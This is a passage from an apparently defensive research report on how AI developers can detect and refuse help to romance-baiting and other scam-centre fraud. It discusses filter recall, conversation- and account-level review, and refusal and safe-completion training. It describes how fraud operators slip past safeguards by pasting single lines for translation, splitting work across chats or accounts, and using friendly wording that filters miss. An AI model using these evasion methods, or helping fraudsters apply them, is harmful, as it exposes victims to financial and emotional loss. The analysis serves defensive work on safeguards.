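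Ruinous losses therefore do lasting damage of their own. The studies also measured such different things that Bai and colleagues could not combine the results numerically, so their comparison of the harm from betrayal with the harm from losing money is their reading of the literature. Many of the studies surveyed people only once, which leaves open whether poor mental health came before the fraud. Even so, the evidence is strong enough to affect the choice of stage. In a romance fraud, the attachment that later causes grief forms during trust-building. A safeguard that blocked every payment demand could save the target's pension, but the target would still grieve the relationship.

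### How ordinary talk isolates a target

The training manuals show that this attachment depends little on suspicious language. Asyalı and colleagues collected 42 manuals from public Telegram channels, ranging from a few pages to more than 200, and stopped analysing them after 26 because they were finding no new tactics. Much of the advice would suit someone sincerely looking for a partner: ask about the other person's day, remember birthdays, answer questions as well as asking them, and reveal personal matters gradually. Workers also learn to let the target comfort them, because people grow attached to those they look after.

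Later the worker starts talking about a shared future. The manuals suggest turning something the target already wants, such as a house or a car, into a joint plan that needs more money. If the target does not want a romance, the worker can talk about family and children instead. Some manuals tell workers to stress that the decision to invest is the target's own, so a classifier that looked for pressure would instead find messages affirming the target's freedom to choose.

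The manuals also call the victims "clients" and the workers "salespeople". When a worker uses these words to ask an AI model for help, the request may look like ordinary customer service.

Dependence becomes isolation when other people no longer hear about the relationship. The criminologist Elisabeth Carter examined this in a 2021 discourse analysis, a close study of how language works within an exchange. According to *Tainted Love* (2023), a systematic review of romance fraud research, Carter found that fraudsters use isolation to deflect suspicion and discourage victims from confiding in family and friends. Carter also described how fraudsters create urgency and provoke strong feelings. Other research in the review compares romance fraud with domestic abuse, in which isolation is a familiar method of control.

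Fraudsters give ordinary-sounding reasons for secrecy. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan describe fraudsters who say it will protect the relationship from other people's judgement. Moving to a private messaging app can pass for convenience, but it takes the target away from the dating site's monitoring and reporting tools. All 26 of Oak and Shafiq's participants said the fraudster discouraged them from discussing the investments, for reasons such as market confidentiality. A fraudster posing as a lover gives different reasons from one posing as a trading mentor, but both deny other people the chance to object.

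### A police fine needs fear

Balcombe notes that romance scams are the most studied genre of internet fraud, and most of the models in the table fit romance scams best. A scam that uses a false police fine can be over in minutes. Spokoyny and colleagues sort scams by length of contact into those that rely on one or a few urgent messages, those that need a conversation of up to a few days, and those that build trust over weeks or months. The shorter kinds usually take less than $2,000 from each victim. Their AI victim does not engage with urgent scams such as false tax debts, because the demand is obvious from the start. Most false police fines are also urgent scams of this kind.

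A police-fine fraud has no courtship and may have no conversation, but it needs what Modic and Lea call plausibility, because the target must believe that the officer is real and that the accusation could be true. An official title and the threat of arrest make the demand believable, as months of affection do in a romance fraud. The police-fine genre therefore includes trust-building only if the term covers whatever makes a demand believable, rather than just a warm relationship. Under that broader definition, every genre in the portfolio includes trust-building, and a safeguard can look for the same function in each.

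A stage of persuasion may keep its function when a fraud changes its story, even though the wording changes. *A Multilingual Behavioral Speech Dataset for Vishing and Social Engineering Detection* presents a collection of scripted phone calls and labels the fraudulent ones for authority, scarcity, urgency, reward and threat. It warns that honest calls can also be urgent or official, and that fraudulent calls can be indirect and low-pressure. Real police forces also set deadlines and threaten penalties. A classifier trained to detect appeals to fear would therefore miss most romance-baiting and flag some genuine notices.

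The harm probably changes as well. Someone who pays a false fine does not lose a supposed partner, as a victim of romance-baiting does, although Bai and colleagues found shame and self-blame after several kinds of fraud. Stopping the demand for payment may therefore prevent nearly all the harm of a false-fine scam, but it cannot do so in romance-baiting.

### What victims remember

Most of this evidence comes from people looking back after they learned the truth, when details that once seemed trivial look like warnings. In the week-long experiment, for example, some participants briefly suspected that their AI partner was not human, but nearly all of them decided it was human. Yet once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight.

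*When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (2026), a study of romance-scam victims outside the West, describes how they tried to work out whether the other person was genuine, so victims are not necessarily careless at the time. It also found that stigma made it hard for them to talk about their doubts. A safeguard based on the warning signs victims list afterwards may therefore rely on signs that were much less clear when they first appeared.

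Victims may also leave out the romance because they are ashamed of it, according to *A Sinister Fattening*, which analyses 143 incidents of cryptocurrency fraud from accounts by people in California. That would make trust-building look less important than it was. On the other hand, people who volunteer for a long interview may be those who were most attached. Official records do not resolve this uncertainty because, as Wen, Ogot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud*, existing systems for classifying cybercrime record contact details and payments but omit the manipulation between them.

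Estimates of how long trust-building takes also vary widely. Oak and Shafiq's participants recalled at least three months. In a conversation that Spokoyny and colleagues recorded with their AI victim, the scammer moved to WhatsApp after five days, brought up Bitcoin within ten, and pressed the supposed victim to install a trading app on day twelve. Reuters' *A scammer's guide* describes seized handbooks, and its headline refers to robbing a target in a week. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found cases lasting up to eight years. One recorded chat does not disprove what 26 people remember, and different groups may work at different speeds. But a developer should not assume that a safeguard will have months to detect a pattern.

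### Where a safeguard can act

Trust-building appears to be much of the reason romance-baiting succeeds, but it gives a safeguard little to detect. The extraction of money is easier to recognise because it usually involves a sum, a reason for paying and often a deadline, but a senior operator may handle it without the model. A developer who targets only payment demands could report high recall on the demands that reach the model while the model continues to write the friendly messages that prepare victims to pay.

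One useful point to examine is the transition from trust-building to extraction, when scammers bring up money but have not yet asked for it. Gressel and colleagues found that workers start claiming financial expertise during trust-building and back this up with fabricated evidence of success. In Spokoyny and colleagues' example, the scammer shared an article about Bitcoin, mentioned a relative's expertise and offered to teach the target, all before suggesting the trading app. About 85% of Oak and Shafiq's participants received fabricated results. A junior worker can therefore ask an AI for money-related content, such as a description of the profits of a person who does not exist, even if the payment demand never passes through that worker's account.

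Repeated demands for money give a model more chances to refuse, because each new fee, tax or recovery offer requires another explanation, which the group may want the model to write or translate. Victims of romance-baiting lose most of their money after the first payment, so a safeguard that misses a $50 stake but stops help with the next requests could still prevent much of the financial loss. It would do less to prevent the emotional injury, because the target may already be deeply attached by then.

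The police-fine scam does not turn gradually towards money, and its false identity and demand may appear in the same message. In romance-baiting, the proof that a person is invented may be in a biography that the worker wrote weeks before first mentioning profits, so a safeguard that checks only the later message will find only talk of a good investment.

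## Choosing what to judge: a message, a conversation or an account

A safeguard can base its decision on one message, a whole conversation, or everything an account has sent. Checking single messages takes the least computing and is the least intrusive. If that were enough to catch romance-baiting, a developer would have little reason to read more.

### Three filters that read one turn at a time

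Gressel and colleagues tested this on commercial filters. They could not ethically send real scam conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days at 30 to 50 turns a day, and 250 dialogues each for tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chats. Three experts on romance-baiting reviewed 40% of the romance dialogues for accuracy. The researchers then ran Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API on every turn, and counted a dialogue as flagged if any of its turns was flagged.

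| Dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The romance row makes the filters look better than they are, because the researchers read the flagged romance dialogues and judged every flag to be mistaken. OpenAI's filter, for example, labelled an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. The dialogue was a fraud, but the filter would have flagged the same joke between an honest couple. Each dialogue had between 210 and 350 turns, so a filter that wrongly flags about one turn in 1,300 will flag nearly a fifth of the dialogues.

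OpenAI and Google built their filters mainly to catch toxic language, so it is unsurprising that both scored zero on tax scams. Llama Guard's results are more informative. Its categories include non-violent crime, which a threat over unpaid tax can trigger, but none covers a stranger being kind.

However, the scams differed in stage as well as genre. The romance dialogues covered contact and trust-building but stopped before extraction, while the tax scams contained threats and the e-commerce scams contained demands to return a fictitious overpayment. Llama Guard might have flagged a romance-baiting dialogue that went on to a payment demand. The researchers left that stage out because a human specialist would probably handle it. Their test is good evidence that these filters miss friendly messages, but it can't separate the effect of the romance story from the effect of the early stage. It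 also doesn't show how a filter would respond if given the whole dialogue.

These filters are becoming outdated. Meta has since released Llama Guard 4, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. *BELLS-O* (2026) compares newer filters, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, by category of harm. Llama Guard 4 detected between 42% and 87% of harmful examples depending on the category, so a good average is weak evidence that a filter will detect romance-baiting. Gressel and colleagues have published their dialogues, so a developer could test a newer filter on them before relying on it.

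General-purpose models also have trouble with single messages. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which uses scam texts from Reddit, tested GPT-5, two Llama models and a Mistral model tuned to detect fraud. All four struggled with romance and wrong-number texts, in which the sender asks only for a reply. *Scam Shield* (2025), a detector that combines several models' votes, had a recall of 73% on romance scams and more than 97% on finance, pet and loan scams. By contrast, models in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) classified 14 of 15 romance scams correctly, but with only 15 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

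### How weak evidence adds up

A friendly message is weak evidence of fraud, but weak evidence can accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that about one conversation in 2,000 is part of a fraud, and that each friendly message is 1.2 times as likely to appear in a fraud as in an honest conversation. The odds of fraud start at about 1 to 2,000, and each friendly message multiplies them by 1.2. They become even after about 42 messages, because 1.2⁴² is slightly more than 2,000.

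Suppose the conversation also contains one strong signal, such as the user describing the sender as an invented person, and this is 50 times more likely in a fraud. That signal moves the odds from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 40. The friendly messages then have to raise the odds only by another factor of 40 to make them even, which takes about 21 messages.

Both totals are too low for real conversations, because the calculation treats every message as independent evidence. Once a safeguard has detected that two people are flirting, another endearment is likely whether or not one of them is a fraudster, so it adds little evidence. If three real messages supplied as much evidence as one independent message, the 42 would become about 125.

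There may also be a limit to how far friendly messages can raise the odds of fraud. Suppose they show only that the conversation is a courtship, and that courtships are five times as common among frauds as among honest conversations. The odds then stop rising at 1 to 400, however many endearments follow. Only another kind of evidence, such as a false identity or a payment that buys nothing, can raise them further. Some evidence lowers them, such as the two people arranging to meet and later talking about the evening they spent together. Reading more therefore helps mainly because a longer record is more likely to contain decisive evidence, and much less because the friendly messages add up.

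### What a conversation shows

In romance-baiting, the turn from intimacy to money is often the decisive sign. In the chat that Spokoyny and colleagues recorded with their AI victim, the fraudster moved from discussing meals and bedtimes to discussing Bitcoin, then asked about the victim's account at Coinbase, a real cryptocurrency exchange. Plenty of honest people discuss Bitcoin, but it is more suspicious when a recent online acquaintance raises it after days of affection and then asks what the other person owns. A safeguard can detect that order only if it has kept the earlier messages.

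*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) measures how much the earlier messages help. Its detector works for the person receiving the messages and reads both sides of the chat. The paper tests it on 128 scam conversations of eight types and 150 honest ones, then on 83 real conversations with romance fraudsters, half of which ran to 469 messages or more. Every version in the table used the same underlying language model.

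| What the detector read | Recall, eight scam types | False positive rate | Recall, real romance fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 25.0% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| The last six messages | 60.9% | 0.0% | 48.2% |
| The whole transcript at once | 96.9% | 1.3% | 97.6% |
| A running summary, plus recent messages and checks on links and contacts | 98.4% | 2.7% | 100% |

The first row exaggerates the difference because that version was a phishing detector, which looks for suspicious links, phone numbers and false brand names. The six-message version is a fairer comparison. Widening its window from four messages to 16 raised recall on the eight scam types from 55.5% to 82.0%, with no false alarms at any width tested.

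The system's perfect score on romance fraud is weak evidence of accuracy, because that collection contains no honest conversations and a detector that flagged everybody would also have scored 100%. The system typically raised its first alarm after six messages, when the talk was still friendly. To test for false alarms, Adnan and colleagues wrote 76 honest conversations that open like scams, including wrong numbers, job offers and bank alerts. The system wrongly flagged five (6.6%). None of the eight kinds of conversation in that set was an online courtship, so the study has no false positive rate for honest couples who met online, the people such a detector is most likely to misjudge.

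Conversation length can also inflate a detector's score. The scam conversations in the first test had a median of 14 turns and the honest ones eight, so a system could have scored well partly by flagging long ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports this problem in its own evaluation and offers a new benchmark in which length varies independently of the correct answer. Adnan and colleagues compared conversations of similar length and found that recall stayed above 96%, so length is unlikely to explain most of their result.

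A longer record helps only if the model acts on it. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 300 conversations about renting a home, 240 of them fraudulent, and revealed the messages in steps. At each step the model could continue, ask for verification, warn the renter or stop. The share of frauds in which a model intervened at all ranged from 0% to 96.3%. Some models also intervened for the wrong reason, such as doubting the agent's identity when the problem was where the money would go. If conversation-level review doesn't work, a developer may therefore need a better model or better instructions rather than a longer transcript.

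The company whose model helps the fraudster has a harder task than a detector on the target's phone, because the conversation it can judge is the one between the operator and the model. That can differ greatly from the conversation between the operator and the target. The operator might paste in nearly all of the chat with the target, or only a single line for translation. An operator could also open a new chat with the model for every line, or use one long chat to answer 20 targets. A safeguard that judges by conversation should therefore try to identify which pasted messages belong to the same target. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to sort messages from the chat app Line into stages of a romance scam, first evaluated messages without context and likewise turned to the user's text history.

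### What an account shows

An account brings together chats that look unrelated. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) found that judging each session separately caught 44.6% of misuse in a test that included phishing, while pooling each user's sessions caught 75.0%. The paper did not test romance fraud, but an account could reveal three things about it that often can't be seen in a single chat.

An account is the smallest unit in which a safeguard could reliably detect more than one of a group's stories. It can show how many identities a user presents. A user who is a divorced architect in one chat and a police officer in another is presenting at least one false identity, unless the writing is fiction or the user is working for other people. An account can also show how many people the user is targeting, and someone courting one person has no need to send the same life story to 30. Finally,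 it can show the genre changing while the structure, an invented person and a payment for nothing, stays the same.

Honest accounts can look similar to fraudulent ones. A translation agency handles other people's love letters and legal notices, a marketing firm writes in several voices to thousands of recipients, and a dating coach rewrites profiles for many clients. Counting names and recipients would flag all of them. The safeguard also has to read the content to check whether anyone is being deceived into paying.

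Companies review activity at this level but publish little about how they do it. In the Poipet case, the records of staff debts and fines would be especially strong evidence if they came from accounts that also wrote to lovers. But OpenAI does not explain how it linked the accounts or how many innocent ones it examined, so outsiders can't calculate recall or a false positive rate for this kind of investigation.

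OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) goes into more detail, although it concerns covert political messaging, not fraud. Investigators matched text that ChatGPT accounts had generated with posts on the social network X. They checked which other accounts repeated the posts, when those accounts had opened and how many followers they had. They connected two groups of accounts partly because both had quoted the same post within a few hours. Elsewhere, only shared images pointed to an earlier operation, which OpenAI judged insufficient to prove a connection.

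This method relies on public posts. Romance-baiting takes place in private messages, where an AI company usually cannot see what happened to the text it produced unless another company or a victim shares that information.

### What other companies can see

The fraud that Spokoyny and colleagues recorded began with about a dozen friendly messages on Truth Social, a social network, none of which mentioned money. All the talk of investment came after the conversation moved to WhatsApp. A bank or cryptocurrency exchange would have seen only a customer making a transfer. Paganini (2025), in *WhatsApp cracks down on 6.8M scam accounts in global takedown*, describes this kind of move between services as a common way for scam centres to avoid detection.

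A lead from WhatsApp began the Poipet investigation, and OpenAI then passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. The case shows that a messaging company can give an AI company a lead even when the requests to the model seem ordinary. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's classifiers had failed, because OpenAI does not mention whether they had already flagged any of the accounts.

In a fraud that OpenAI described in 2025, the operators had the model translate a fake investors' group chat in a single block. The model had no way to tell whether the text would reach anyone as a real discussion, and a target could not know that one author had written all the investors' messages. OpenAI's investigators could see the deception directly because the operators had, by chance, also sent a recruiting text to one of them, and the WhatsApp messages that followed showed the target's side of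 the fraud. When WhatsApp later banned the groups, the operators generated messages blaming a competitor for false reports. That explanation is plausible on its own, but not to a company that knows why the ban happened.

Some of this cooperation is now large. Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026) reports that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, gave police data about suspicious activity on its platforms. ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, adds that the operation led to 21 arrests. Meta also closed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres in 2025. These counts can't show how many of the accounts belonged to honest people or how quickly the groups came back. OpenAI reports that large scam centres very often change some of their behaviour and try to restart after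 a ban, and gives this as one reason for companies to keep sharing what they learn.

Sharing signals can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly marks a phone number as fraudulent and three others act on it, an honest person loses four accounts and may never find out which company made the error. It is safer to investigate an account because of a shared signal than to ban it.

### What reading more costs

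The largest drawback is the loss of privacy, which mostly affects honest people. If one conversation in 2,000 is part of a fraud, a safeguard that reads all of them examines 1,999 honest conversations for each fraudulent one it could find. Those honest conversations can be about illness, debt or trouble at home. When a user pastes in a chat with someone else, the safeguard also reads the words of a person who never agreed to any review.

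Adnan and colleagues designed their system around this problem. They used models that an organisation can run on its own computers, partly because an outside provider can change its data retention rules at any time. The system also keeps a running summary, which avoids sending the full transcript to the model for every decision. But a summary of someone's private life is still sensitive, and it leaves out evidence. When the researchers gave the system only the summary, recall fell from 98.4% to 93.8%. The missing details included inconsistencies in who the other person claimed to be, which are among the better signs of a false identity.

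Asking for consent to review messages works well when the person asked is the scammer's target. According to ThaiCERT, Meta's Messenger can ask users to share recent messages for an AI review when a new contact behaves like a scammer. The user has an interest in agreeing, and Meta doesn't have to read every chat to offer the choice. An AI company trying to stop the sender can't rely on consent, because a fraudster would decline.

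Delay is another drawback. A model has to answer each request before later evidence arrives, and it can't take back a translation that the operator has already sent. In the invented example, a safeguard that waited for even odds would have helped with the first 41 messages. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early a warning could come. They built 11,573 short scam histories from reports to the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation, and asked models to predict when a conversation was about to reach its final stage, such as a request for payment. When the threshold was set so that 10% of the safer turns caused false alarms, the warnings came on average two turns or fewer before that stage.

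General-purpose models did badly in this test. The best of the four scored 69.9 out of 100 at ranking turns by risk, while a simple rule based only on how many turns had passed scored 77.6. BERT, a much smaller and older model that the researchers had trained on the task, scored 83.4. The four models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, are well behind current ones, so newer models may do better. However, Sun and colleagues also found that the first contact was often ambiguous, and sometimes the exchange after it was too. In those cases, even a stronger model would lack the evidence it needs, because the conversation does not yet contain it.

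An account also doesn't always correspond to one person, since several workers may share one or one worker may use several. The influence operators in OpenAI's June report wrote about keeping backup accounts and separating their activity, and a fraud group could do the same. Isak and Dressman assumed in their test that each user kept to one account, so their 75.0% figure does not apply to users who split their work. A company can look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card or device, but families and internet café customers also share devices.

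When operators reach the model through chat software, the account may belong to the software's maker and serve both honest and fraudulent customers. Closing it would cut off all of them, so the AI company would need the maker to mark which customer sent each request. Judging messages, conversations or accounts also can't catch what happens outside the company's model, such as a manager writing the payment demand by hand or a group running a freely available model on its own machines.

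A reasonable objection to wider reading is that it puts millions of private conversations under inspection to catch a small minority, the most capable of whom will move elsewhere. But judging single messages also harms honest people. A filter that checks only one friendly line can't catch romance-baiting without also flagging honest affection. Context also often clears a user. One of the phone messages that Adnan and colleagues tested was a prank, recognisable only to someone who knew the context. A colleague's request for gift cards looks like a common fraud until later messages show that the recipient checked it through the normal channels.

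A safeguard can limit the intrusion by expanding its review in steps. Adnan and colleagues' system first reviews a chat after three messages, then every five messages if it has found nothing worrying, or every two if the threat is high. An AI company could treat accounts similarly by judging the current conversation first and opening the account's history only after a strong signal, such as an invented identity combined with talk of money. This would keep most users' histories unopened, but it would miss a worker whose chats are all harmless individually, the case that account-level review is best placed to catch. The company would therefore still depend on outside tips to find some of the groups that divide their work most carefully.

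The choice between judging a message, a conversation or an account also limits which safeguards can be used. Unless a product carries over memories from earlier chats, the model answering a request has only the current conversation as evidence. Refusal training can teach it to use that evidence. Using evidence from the rest of the account, or from another company, requires a separate classifier or a human investigator.

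## Training the model itself to decline

The model that answers a request has to read the conversation anyway, so training it to decline does not expose users' messages to anyone new. The difficulty is getting it to learn the intended rule from its training examples.

### From example refusals to a written policy

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and honest requests with full answers, then adjust the model to make those responses more likely. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, express the balance as

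total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on honest requests)

The loss measures how unlikely the model is to give the desired response, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A higher α makes the model better at refusing harmful requests but can make it refuse honest requests more often.

Reinforcement learning instead scores answers that the model writes itself. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which the model writes several answers to the same request. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the request is for a fake police notice, and the model writes two refusals, which score 1, and two compliant answers, which score 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each refusal has an advantage of +1 and each compliant answer has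 an advantage of −1. Training then makes refusals more likely. The scores can come from fixed rules or from another model that applies the developer's policy.

A newer method, deliberative alignment, teaches the model to reason about the written policy before it answers. OpenAI used it for its o1 and o3 models. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, outline how the company produces the training examples:

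1. Developers attach the relevant policy to a request and tell a model to consult it.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then its answer.
3. A second model checks the answer against the policy, and developers discard the unsafe ones.
4. Developers remove the policy from the request and train the new model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.

The new model therefore learns to apply the policy without having the text in its prompt, and reinforcement learning then refines the behaviour. This approach is attractive for refusing fraud because a policy can define deceptive intent by its elements, a false belief and a gain that depends on that belief. A model that reasons from those elements could apply them to a type of fraud that was absent from its training examples.

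### Judging the answer instead of the user

A model that decides whether to refuse based on the user's apparent purpose can be misled by tone. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. It answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded more dangerous.

OpenAI's response was safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in 2025. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. During reinforcement learning, graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and multiply the two:

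reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. Detailed instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods might score 0.6 and 1, for the highest reward, 0.6. OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make the harm materially easier to carry out. The model should still refuse if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

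Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, comparing two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer when the purpose was unclear and about as safe when it was malicious, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity, which presumably include fraud. Outside reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, but other researchers have taken up the idea. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives, and its own method keeps the model's refusals but makes them more constructive.

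Safe completion works best when the model can leave out the dangerous detail. For example, if someone asks how romance-baiting works, the model can explain the pattern without writing the messages. But an affectionate message has no dangerous detail to remove, and a translation can't be made high-level. If the grader is given only the message, the translation might score 1 for both helpfulness and safety, while a polite refusal might get 0.3. Training would then teach the model to translate for the fraudster.

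The graders read the prompt as well as the answer, so the earlier conversation can change the result. Suppose the user has said that the suitor does not exist and that the recipient will soon be asked for money. If the policy counts a message that supports this lie as unsafe, the translation's safety score might fall to 0.2. Its reward would then also be 0.2, below the refusal's 0.3. Safe completion can therefore handle friendly fraud messages, but only if the policy and the graders consider who will receive the text and what that person will believe. That requires much of the judgement about intent that the method was designed to avoid.

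### Learning the topic instead of the deception

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 requests. Half are fraudulent investment messages, which the model should refuse, and half are honest messages about travel, recipes and family. A model that refused whenever someone was being deceived would get all 1,000 right, but so would a model that refused whenever the text mentioned investment. The second rule is much simpler, but a model that learned it would refuse an honest adviser's newsletter and help a fraudster who pretended to be in love with the victim.

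Researchers call this shortcut learning. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Only the pretence is dishonest, but refusal training can also link refusals to making a video, endorsing a product or even asking for help. To measure the effect, they removed the harmful part of each harmful training request and tested models on what remained. Before refusal training, a Llama 3 model with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training only on refusals, it refused all of them. Giving honest examples most of the weight (α = 0.2) reduced the refusal rate to 71%.

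The choice of honest examples mattered more than their number. With about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the Llama model refused 57% of ordinary requests in one test and 96% of school maths problems. With only 248 honest examples built from the harmful requests, it refused 21% and 1%. But the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse in one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, and it still refused 59% of the honest requests in the hardest test. The researchers retrained small, older models from an unsafe starting point and counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry", so commercial models are unlikely to show the same percentages.

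Liu and colleagues tracked a model during reinforcement learning and found that it picked up shortcuts in a particular order. For about the first 40 training steps, it relied on the hidden formatting around a user's request. Between steps 40 and 100, it seemed to rely more on alarming words. After that, nearly every answer got the full score of 1 and learning almost stopped. The advantage formula helps explain why, because when all the answers to a request score 1, none is above average and the model has nothing to learn from them. A developer who looked only at the scores would think the model was almost perfectly safe, when it had mostly learned to react to alarming words.

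Their remedy includes finding the words that most affect a refusal and writing honest requests that contain the same words. Together with a correction for the formatting problem, this cut wrongful refusals by more than 58%. It should help with fraud genres that have their own vocabulary, such as investment and police fines. Romance-baiting is likely to cause the opposite error, because friendly words appear mostly in honest conversations. A model could learn that affection means a request is safe, and adding honest examples would strengthen that association. The model needs warmly worded deceptive examples in which the evidence of fraud lies elsewhere.

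### The AI Security Institute's fraud tests

The UK AI Security Institute's study of romance scams, boss scams and identity theft suggests how much refusals depended on the type of request in models current in 2025. Mai and colleagues tested 14 models with fixed sequences of 12 prompts, two for each part of the offender's work. GPT-4.1 graded the 20,088 responses from 1,674 sequences for how usable they were to a criminal. On the six-point scale, 1 is a refusal or no response, 2 is generic information, 4 is material ready for use, and 6 is a tool that needs almost no human direction.

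Of these responses, 88.5% scored 2 or below. A score of 2 means that the model answered, but too generally to be much use, so 88.5% is not a refusal rate. Only 5.6% scored 4 or above. Outsiders had altered two of the models to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of those models' responses scored 4 or above, which suggests that safety training reduces usable help.

| Crime | Average score, openly criminal purpose | Average score, legitimate-sounding purpose |
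|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 1.17 | 1.89 |
| Impersonating a boss | 1.62 | A smaller rise |
| Romance scam | 1.46 | A smaller rise |

Mai and colleagues give the exact legitimate-purpose scores for romance and boss scams only in a chart. They print the criminal-purpose scores for these two crimes as unlabelled pairs, and the table uses the first number in each pair on the assumption that it is the score for usable help. The size of the effect is also uncertain. They give identity theft the largest rise, 0.72, but report an average rise across models of 0.86. An average should not exceed the largest value it combines, so the two figures may come from different calculations.

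When users openly admitted a criminal purpose, models gave slightly more usable help with the two social scams than with identity theft, whose prompts were more technical. This fits the idea that refusals are strongest on requests that look like hacking. The social requests may also have been easier to answer usefully, since inventing a dating profile takes less expertise than a computer attack.

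Reasoning models' judgement of intent can also be unreliable. One model refused a request about impersonating a boss because the series of questions pointed to malicious intent, but in another run it answered the same prompt with technical details. Across the reasoning models, longer reasoning was associated with more usable help. This does not show that reasoning weakens refusals, because a detailed answer probably takes more reasoning than a refusal.

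The 88.5% figure is less reassuring for a developer concerned with romance-baiting, because only two of the 12 prompts in each sequence concerned engagement with the target, which is where scam workers mainly use AI. A model could refuse to plan a romance scam and still translate every message in it. The study also did not test investment, gambling or police-fine scams, and developers have since replaced most of the models it tested.

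### A training grid with 24 cells

A developer can make the topic shortcut useless by training on honest and deceptive versions of every kind of story. The four Poipet genres and three persuasion stages give 12 combinations, or 24 cases with both versions of each. The grid below counts repeat extraction as extraction, because each new fee again requires a false reason and a payment. Each box lists the honest case first.

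| Genre | Contact | Trust-building | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | A real person introduces themselves / an operator introduces an invented one | A couple exchange affection / an operator feigns it | A partner asks to share the cost of a real trip / an operator asks for the fare for a trip that will not happen |
| Investment | A licensed adviser offers a service / a fake expert offers one | The adviser reports real results / the fake expert reports invented profits | The adviser bills a client / the fake expert asks for a stake in nothing |
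| Gambling | A licensed company advertises a bonus / a fake platform advertises one | Staff explain a real balance / an operator describes imaginary winnings | The company states its real deposit terms / the platform charges to release the winnings |
| Police fine | A police force notifies a driver of an offence / an impostor invents one | An officer explains how to check the notice / an impostor vouches for a false case file | The force requests a penalty that is due / the impostor demands one that nobody owes |

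Each combination of genre and stage should include matched pairs of conversations in which only an earlier fact shows whether the final request is part of a fraud. If every combination has equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate requests, a rule based on genre, stage or both will be right only half the time.

The evidence of deception also has to vary, or the model will learn a new shortcut. If every deceptive case stated that the sender does not exist, the model could learn to refuse any request containing that statement, including a novelist's. Some deceptive cases should therefore rely on contradictory identities or a payment that buys nothing, and some honest cases should include a pseudonym, a fictional character or a large sum of money. The honest and deceptive conversations should be about the same length.

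*PsyScam* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sorts the persuasion in scam reports into nine techniques, including authority, fear, urgency, liking and promises of riches. The developer can use this list as another check on the variety of the training cases. If fear appeared only in the deceptive police cases, a model could learn to refuse every stern official letter. The developer can prevent this by using each technique in both honest and deceptive cases.

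Filling the grid would take a lot of work, mainly because people have to check the conversations. At 100 conversations per cell, two reviewers spending 15 minutes each on all 2,400 would need 1,200 hours in total, or 30 working weeks for one person, not counting time to settle disagreements. Each extra language needs its own check, since a translated conversation may no longer sound natural. The 248 examples that helped Xue and colleagues would come to about ten per cell and take roughly three weeks to review at the same rate. But their examples were single requests with visibly harmful counterparts, and longer conversations may need more.

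Ma and colleagues reduced the work by having an AI model suggest labels for people to check. The model suggested too many techniques but rarely missed a real one, so reviewers could focus on removing the wrong ones. Even so, their labelled set contains only 1,126 reports. The AI Security Institute limited its study to three crimes because experts had to validate each scenario, which suggests that knowledgeable reviewers may be harder to find than funding.

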